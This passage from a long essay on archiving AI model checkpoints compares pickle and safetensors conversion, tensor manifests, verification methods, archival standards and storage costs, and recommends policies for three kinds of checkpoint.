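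Both papers propose moving the hashing to graphics processors. Gan and Ghodsi hashed up to 269 times faster than on a CPU, though the gain for SHA-256 was much smaller because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The extra speed matters to a company that verifies a model every time it starts, but an archive doesn't need it because it checks each conversion once and can wait ten minutes.

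The faster methods also make the check harder to repeat decades later. Gan and Ghodsi divide the data into 8,192-byte blocks and combine the blocks' hashes in a tree, so the result differs from an ordinary SHA-256 of the same bytes. Anyone repeating the check would need to know the block size and how the tree was built. With a tensor manifest, an archive can use ordinary SHA-256 and still save time by hashing several tensors at once.

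### Comparing the models' outputs

An archivist can also run the original and the converted model on the same inputs and compare the results. This tests what a manifest does not cover, such as whether the model's code accepts the copy's tensor names, whether the settings and tokenizer are correct, and whether the copy still has the scale and zero point for any quantised weights. If the original runs and the copy does not, the conversion has lost something that a researcher will need.

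Comparing a model's outputs before and after conversion is weak evidence that the weights were preserved, because any test covers only a few inputs. Hugging Face's script tests a language model on the first ten entries of its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 entries and the model has a separate output layer, the conversion could scramble the input embeddings of the other 49,990 without affecting the result. A test would also miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, unless the test included that phrase.

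Small differences in output are also hard to interpret. Computers round floating-point numbers after each step, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) is 0, because −99,999,999 rounds to −100,000,000. Different processors and versions of PyTorch add numbers in different orders, so two machines can get slightly different outputs from identical weights. A tolerance wide enough to allow for this could also hide a small edit.

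Running the original and converted models to compare them may also be dangerous, since the original usually has to be loaded, sometimes with ordinary pickle. It makes sense to compare the manifests first, then run both models on the same software and hardware.

A high similarity score does not show that conversion preserved the weights exactly. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that samples a model's weights to determine which other model it came from. The tool gave a heavily rounded copy of the language model Mistral-7B a score of 0.998 against the original, even though the rounding had changed nearly all the bytes. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Such a tool could still help an archive work out where an unlabelled copy came from.

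### A faithful copy of a bad original

If the manifests match and the archivist has accounted for every name, the copy contains the weights in the original file, but they may not be the weights the laboratory trained. If someone overwrote numbers in a storage before the file reached the archive, both manifests will contain the altered tensor's hash. The manifests will also agree if someone swapped two tensors in `data.pkl`, because both programs follow the edited instructions.

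If the laboratory hashed the original file before the change, an archive could use that hash to detect the change in the original. A tensor manifest from the laboratory would be more useful in one respect, because an archive could use it to check a copy in any format, even if the original file no longer existed. Laboratories could make a manifest at release in a few minutes of computing time.

### The conversion record

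Sharif's proposal includes a record for models whose weights somebody has rounded to fewer bits. It gives the hashes of the source and the result, the method, the name of the tool and a hash of the tool itself, with a date and a signature. For each layer, it also gives both hashes and the size of the rounding error. An archive can adapt this for conversions that should have no error at all. The record for each checkpoint would contain:

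- the file hashes of the original and the copy
- both tensor manifests, with the version of the rules used to make them
- the label for each name, with the details of every alias and the reason for every exclusion
- the number of unused bytes in each storage
- the names, versions, settings and hashes of the converter and the second reader
- any functions that staff approved for the restricted loader
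- the date, the person responsible and the machines used
- the result, including any mismatch and how staff resolved it
- for an output test, the inputs, outputs, tolerance, software versions and hardware.

An archive with a manifest still needs the copy's file hash, because the manifest leaves out the text notes in the safetensors header. Each manifest would be roughly 100 kB for a model with a thousand tensors. The archive should keep the record, like its other hashes, on a separate system from the checkpoints.

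## Should an archive convert old checkpoints before storing them?

An archive should keep the original file of almost every checkpoint it accepts. It can also make a data-only copy, either at intake or when a researcher asks for one, and the better time depends on what the checkpoint contains. There are four possible policies:

- keep only the original
- convert it and discard the original
- keep both the original and the converted copy
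- keep the original and convert it when someone needs it.

An archive that keeps only the original checkpoint leaves each researcher to handle the pickle file. If the archive converts the file on request, its staff handle the pickle instead and can give the converted copy to the next researcher who needs it.

*Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems* (Tonkin and Tourte, 2024) found little established practice for preserving machine-learning data. The ratings in this table are therefore a judgement based on how the formats work, not a published standard.

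| | Keep only the original | Convert and discard | Keep both | Convert on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe opening | Poor: every user faces the pickle | Good | Good if users receive only the copy | Good once staff have converted it |
| Readability after decades | Depends on the user finding a working parser | Good for the tensors | Good for the tensors | Depends on the archive keeping a working parser |
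| Value as evidence | Full | Poor: nobody can check the laboratory's hash again | Full | Full |
| Completeness | Full | Loses whatever the converter leaves out | Full | Full |
| Cost | One file | One file, sometimes much smaller, plus the conversion | Up to twice the storage, plus the conversion | One file at first, and work only on checkpoints that people request |
| New chances for error | None at intake | Mistakes are permanent | Staff can redo a bad conversion | Staff can redo it, but the model's makers may no longer be there to help |

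### What archives do with originals

Many digital archives follow OAIS (the Open Archival Information System), a reference model that separates what a depositor sends, what the archive stores and what a user receives. According to Scholars Portal, a Canadian library service, the stored package includes the original files and, if the archive chooses, normalised copies. ARTOP's *Archive File Normalisation Policy*, from a university archive, defines normalisation as migrating a file from its original format to a new one.

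An archive can store the original pickle checkpoint, the safetensors copy and the conversion record in one package. It can then give researchers a separate package containing only the safetensors copy, the model's code and its settings, so that they don't open the pickle by mistake.

Under OAIS, an archive should also keep the information people need to interpret a file. metaarchivist's blog post *Algorithms, Archives, and the Layers We Usually Forget* applies this to machine learning. Its list of what to preserve includes the model's weights, its architecture, its training code and the steps that prepare its inputs and outputs. Converting a checkpoint to safetensors covers only the weights.

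Archivematica, free software for processing deposits, keeps the original files even when it normalises them, so that the archive can migrate or emulate them later. Samvera's *Archivematica recommendations* lists the choices staff have at this step: make a preservation copy, make a copy only for users, or store the original alone.

An archive that keeps its original pickle files could convert them again if a better format than safetensors appears. McLellan described a similar case with video in a 2010 article in *Information Standards Quarterly*. Archivematica converted video to MPEG-2, which loses some detail, because the free tools of the time could not write a better format, Motion JPEG2000. Once a suitable tool appeared, archives would be able to convert the originals again and discard the MPEG-2 versions.

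### Migration or emulation?

Converting a checkpoint to safetensors is a form of migration, in which an archive moves data to a newer format before the old one becomes unreadable. The main alternative is emulation, in which the archive keeps the old file and recreates the hardware and software needed to open it. For a checkpoint from 2019, this might mean running a 2019 version of PyTorch in a virtual machine.

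Archivists have argued for decades about whether to convert old files to newer formats (migration) or recreate the systems that can read them (emulation). *Trustworthy 100-Year Digital Objects*, a paper from 2004, quotes both sides. Supporters of emulation said that migration was slow, expensive and likely to corrupt information, and that automatic conversion was rarely possible. Critics replied that emulation also depends on standards, so if a manufacturer had not followed a standard exactly, the emulator would inherit the flaw.

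The complaint about automatic conversion applies to only part of a checkpoint. A program can convert the tensors, and a second program can check every byte. Custom Python objects are much harder to convert because their meaning depends on code outside the file.

Converting a file to a new format is hard to reverse and can leave the file permanently unusable, as *A Multi-agent Based Digital Preservation Model* (2014) warns. The thesis advises weighing this danger against the risk that the old format becomes obsolete. An archive that keeps the original file avoids most of the danger because it can redo the conversion.

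Emulation preserves behaviour that depends on old software, such as the way PyTorch 1.5 divided integers. It doesn't protect against a payload, which would run on an emulated 2019 computer just as it would on a real one. It can also be a lot of work. *Enabling stable preservation of ML algorithms in high-energy physics with petrifyML* (Buckley, Corpe and colleagues, 2025) describes packaging a complete software environment with every model as "cumbersome and slow". Even the right software may not reproduce old results exactly. Tonkin and Tourte cite a finding that the same experiment is likely to give significantly different results on different machine-learning platforms.

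An archive can convert the weights to safetensors and then load them into the model's original code, inside an emulated copy of its old environment. The researcher then gets the old software's behaviour without running the pickle. If the old environment has no safetensors library, a short Python program can read the file instead.

### Official guidance on model formats

National institutions have begun to describe model formats but give little advice on choosing between them. *New File Format Research and Documentation on the Sustainability of Digital Formats* (Murray, Caringola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Library of Congress published a description of PyTorch's file format in the first half of 2025. The description is not an endorsement, since the Library's *Sustainability of Digital Formats* explains that the Library may describe a format that is not preferred, or even acceptable,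 for its collections.

The Library of Congress lists its format preferences separately, in the *Recommended Formats Statement 2025-2026*, which has categories for datasets, for software and video games, and for email, among others, but none for AI models. *File Format Flair for the Holidays!* (Murray, Caringola and colleagues, 2025) announced plans to work on AI formats from 2026, so more guidance may follow. The Library mostly describes formats that it already holds or expects to receive.

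The UK's National Archives runs PRONOM, a registry that helps archives identify their files. The National Archives' *About PRONOM* says the registry covers over 2,000 formats and records their signatures, the small byte patterns that identify each format. A program called DROID scans files for these patterns.

The National Archives' *Release V123* (2026) added three entries for GGUF to PRONOM, one for each version of the format. *Release V125* (2026) added NumPy's array format in September. Neither of these releases nor January's *Release V122* (2026) added pickle or safetensors.

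DROID can easily recognise GGUF files because the signature in The National Archives' *GGML Universal File (GGUF)* (2026) is the identifier and version number at the start of the file. Safetensors files have neither, so a reliable signature for them would be harder to write. Software that recognises only the outer layer of a PyTorch checkpoint could report it as an ordinary ZIP file, without indicating that it contains pickle data.

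Johnston, May and Beasley explain that the US National Archives' framework for assessing format risks covers more than 750 formats and draws on PRONOM and the Library of Congress descriptions, among other sources. Gaps in those two could therefore carry over into the framework.

Particle physicists have given more definite advice, because they want to rerun one another's published models. Araz, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches guide to reusable ML models in LHC analyses*, consider pickle unsuitable for long-term storage because it ties the model to Python, is sensitive to versions, and depends on particular versions of other packages. Buckley and colleagues go further, writing that a pickle file without the right software around it "cannot be considered model preservation".

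That judgement was about scikit-learn models, which people normally pickle as whole objects. It is too harsh for a PyTorch state dict, because a state dict needs only a few standard functions and several programs can read it without Python.

The physicists recommend ONNX for neural networks, but experience has made them more cautious. *Les Houches 2019 Physics at TeV Colliders* (2020) described ONNX as a "strong guarantee" that a trained network would remain usable. Three years later, Araz and colleagues asked whether a 2023 ONNX file would still give identical results in 2050. They noted that industry had developed such formats to move models between platforms quickly. They wanted archives to re-export their models periodically and test for changes.

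Buckley and colleagues then found a failure that arose much sooner. For a while, with default settings, their converter and the newest version of ONNX produced files that the newest version of OnnxRuntime, the usual program for running them, could not load. Choosing an older version of the format solved the problem. An archive therefore still has work to do after converting checkpoints at intake, whichever format it chooses.

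### What laboratories have promised to keep

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment does not specify a file format or mention the model's code, its tokenizer or the state needed to resume training.

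Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process on January 5, 2026, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The format matters less while Anthropic exists, because the company presumably has the software and staff to open its own files. It would matter a great deal if the company closed and an outside archive received the weights, because the archive would need a description of the files just as the people who could write one were leaving. A laboratory could prepare now by publishing the format and a tensor manifest for each retired model, without releasing any weights.

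### Arguments about converting at intake

The main reason to convert early is that the people who understand the file and the software that can read it are still available. Getting help later can take years. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public*, a team at Google worked with the museum for five years to make AlexNet's source code public.

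Conversion can lose information about a model, as an example from Buckley and colleagues shows. ATLAS, an experiment at CERN, converts its decision-tree models to a compact format called MVAUtils, which does not record how many inputs a model takes. The team's conversion tool, petrifyML, therefore guesses the number from the first few trees. In one published model, no tree used the last input, so nothing in the file showed that it existed. Whoever trained the model could have supplied the number.

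The same example also supports keeping originals, because an earlier conversion had lost the information. Buckley and colleagues write that the original files in this field are often unreleased or "completely lost". They recommend converting directly from the original whenever it exists, to avoid a long chain of formats.

One argument for waiting to convert is that old weights have stayed readable without help from their makers. Burn, a machine-learning library written in Rust, can read both PyTorch's current ZIP files and its earliest TAR files, including older versions of AlexNet and SqueezeNet. An archive could store the source code of such a reader with its checkpoints. It could also collect each model's code and documentation at intake without converting anything.

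Another advantage of waiting is that converters improve. Hugging Face's early conversion script left no record of duplicate tensor names, so an archive that used it and discarded the originals could not recover those names.

Supporters of early conversion can reply that trying to convert a file is a good way to inspect it. The attempt may reveal that part of a large model is missing, or that the file needs a class whose code nobody sent. The depositor can often fix such problems within days at intake, but may be unable to thirty years later. An archive can get most of this benefit without keeping a converted copy by making a tensor manifest at intake, because the parser has to find and read every tensor.

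Early conversion also means that later users never need to run the pickle. Converting the file on request has the same benefit, but staff will have to relearn an old format first, and they may be tempted to load the file with ordinary pickle if the parser no longer works.

The objections to conversion are much stronger when the archive discards the original. A laboratory's published hash or signature covers the original bytes and cannot match a safetensors copy. The archive can sign a record that links the two files, and a researcher can check that record while both exist. Once the original is gone, the researcher has to trust the archive's statement that the copy came from it.

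A faulty converter can repeat the same error across a whole collection. Suppose an archive converts 10,000 checkpoints with a tool that ignores strides, and 3% of the files contain a matrix stored column by column. The tool would scramble matrices in 300 models without reporting an error. If the archive kept the originals, staff can find the affected files by reading the strides in `data.pkl` and convert them again. If it discarded the originals, it may not know which models are wrong.

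Checking with an independent second reader would probably catch this fault before anyone deleted anything, but it could not recover material that the archive deliberately left out and later wanted.

Keeping both the original and the converted file resolves most of the objections on each side, but the archive has to pay for the extra storage and the conversion work. If researchers request only 5% of 10,000 checkpoints over thirty years, converting on request means 500 conversions instead of 10,000. Most of the saving would come from unusual files that need a person's attention, since ordinary state dicts take only minutes of computer time.

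### What storage costs

The 140 GB of 16-bit weights in a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) make up only a small part of a full training checkpoint. This breakdown assumes that the laboratory trained with Adam and kept a second, more precise copy of the weights, because small changes can disappear when a computer rounds them to 16 bits:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size |
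|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's first running average | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's second running average | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 14 | 980 GB |

Some laboratories store the averages with fewer bits, and others save no separate 16-bit weights, so real checkpoints vary. With these sizes, the policies need the following storage for one copy of each file:

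| Policy | 16-bit state dict | Training checkpoint, converting only the 16-bit weights | Training checkpoint, converting every tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the original | 140 GB | 980 GB | 980 GB |
| Convert and discard | 140 GB | 140 GB | 980 GB |
| Keep both | 280 GB | 1,120 GB | 1,960 GB |
| Convert on request | 140 GB, then 280 GB | 980 GB, then 1,120 GB | 980 GB, then 1,960 GB |

Discarding the original state dict saves 140 GB compared with keeping both the original and the converted file. If the archive keeps three copies of everything and pays $100 per terabyte a year for each, it saves 0.14 × 3 × $100 = $42 a year per model. This is small compared with the cost of training such a model, but an archive with a thousand of them would save $42,000 a year.

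An archive that keeps both the original checkpoint and a safetensors copy could save space by not storing the same data twice. PyTorch does not compress its ZIP files, so the bytes in the storages often appear unchanged in the safetensors copy. The archive could delete these duplicate storages from the original and keep the rest, including `data.pkl` and the ZIP directory, with a list of where each storage belongs. A program could later rebuild the original and check it against the original file's hash.

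Rebuilding the original checkpoint from a safetensors copy works only if the copy contains every byte of every storage, or if the archive saves the missing bytes separately. Staff would have to rebuild the file and check its hash against the original's before deleting anything. This method is a suggestion, not established practice, and the archive would have to maintain another program to use it.

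### Three kinds of checkpoint

The recommendations below are likewise proposals based on the evidence and arguments above, not rules that archives already follow.

If a checkpoint is a plain state dict, the archive should keep both the original and the converted file. PyTorch's restricted loader can open most state dicts, a second program can check the result, and the conversion loses little. If doubling the storage would force the archive to turn other models away, it can keep the original with a tensor manifest and convert on request. The delay adds little risk because plain state dicts are the easiest checkpoints to read without PyTorch.

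For many state dicts, missing documentation is a bigger problem than the format. HEPData, an archive for particle physics, holds a PyTorch `.pth` file from an ATLAS search for new particles. The deposit includes the network's Python code, but Araz and colleagues found no description of the input and output variables, or of how to use the code. Converting the weights to safetensors would not add that information. Staff with an hour to talk to a depositor should ask about the inputs and outputs.

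An archive that receives a whole-object file should keep the original and convert a copy at intake, because delay does the most harm with this type of file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a custom class will not load without its definition, so the archive should ask for the code and all library versions before it accepts the file.

If the laboratory can still run the model, it should also export a state dict from its own system and publish a manifest. The archive can compare this export with the weights that a parser reads from the original file. A mismatch might mean that someone tampered with the weights or that the laboratory exported a different version. The archive should also save the object's other attributes, such as labels and settings, as text.

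The depositor should run some test inputs through the original model while the old software still works. For MVAUtils files, for example, the petrifyML tool writes one script that runs the original model and another that runs the converted one on the same random inputs, then compares the results. Buckley and colleagues say this is not a comprehensive check but will probably catch most problems. The script for the original model needs the old physics software, so the test becomes harder to run as that software ages. An archive that saves the inputs and outputs can test a converted copy later without running the original again.

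For a full training checkpoint, the archive should keep the original, convert the weights at intake and convert the rest only when someone needs it. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a converted copy of the 16-bit weights adds 14% to the storage, whereas converting every tensor would double it. Most researchers will want to run the model and will never need the optimiser's state. The archive should record which set of weights it converted, because a checkpoint may contain several.

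The manifest should cover every tensor in the checkpoint, including those the archive has not converted. Staff should also store the exact version of the training software. Someone who wants to resume training in 2050 will need all of this, and the laboratory is the best place to get it.

Laboratories often save many checkpoints during one training run. A hundred checkpoints at 980 GB each would take 98 TB. If the archive kept five in full and only the 16-bit weights of the other 95, it would need 4.9 + 13.3 = 18.2 TB. Discarding originals is reasonable if the archive would otherwise have to refuse most of the series. The archive should keep the file hashes, the pickle instructions and the full manifest for each original it discards, and delete nothing until a second program has checked the copy.
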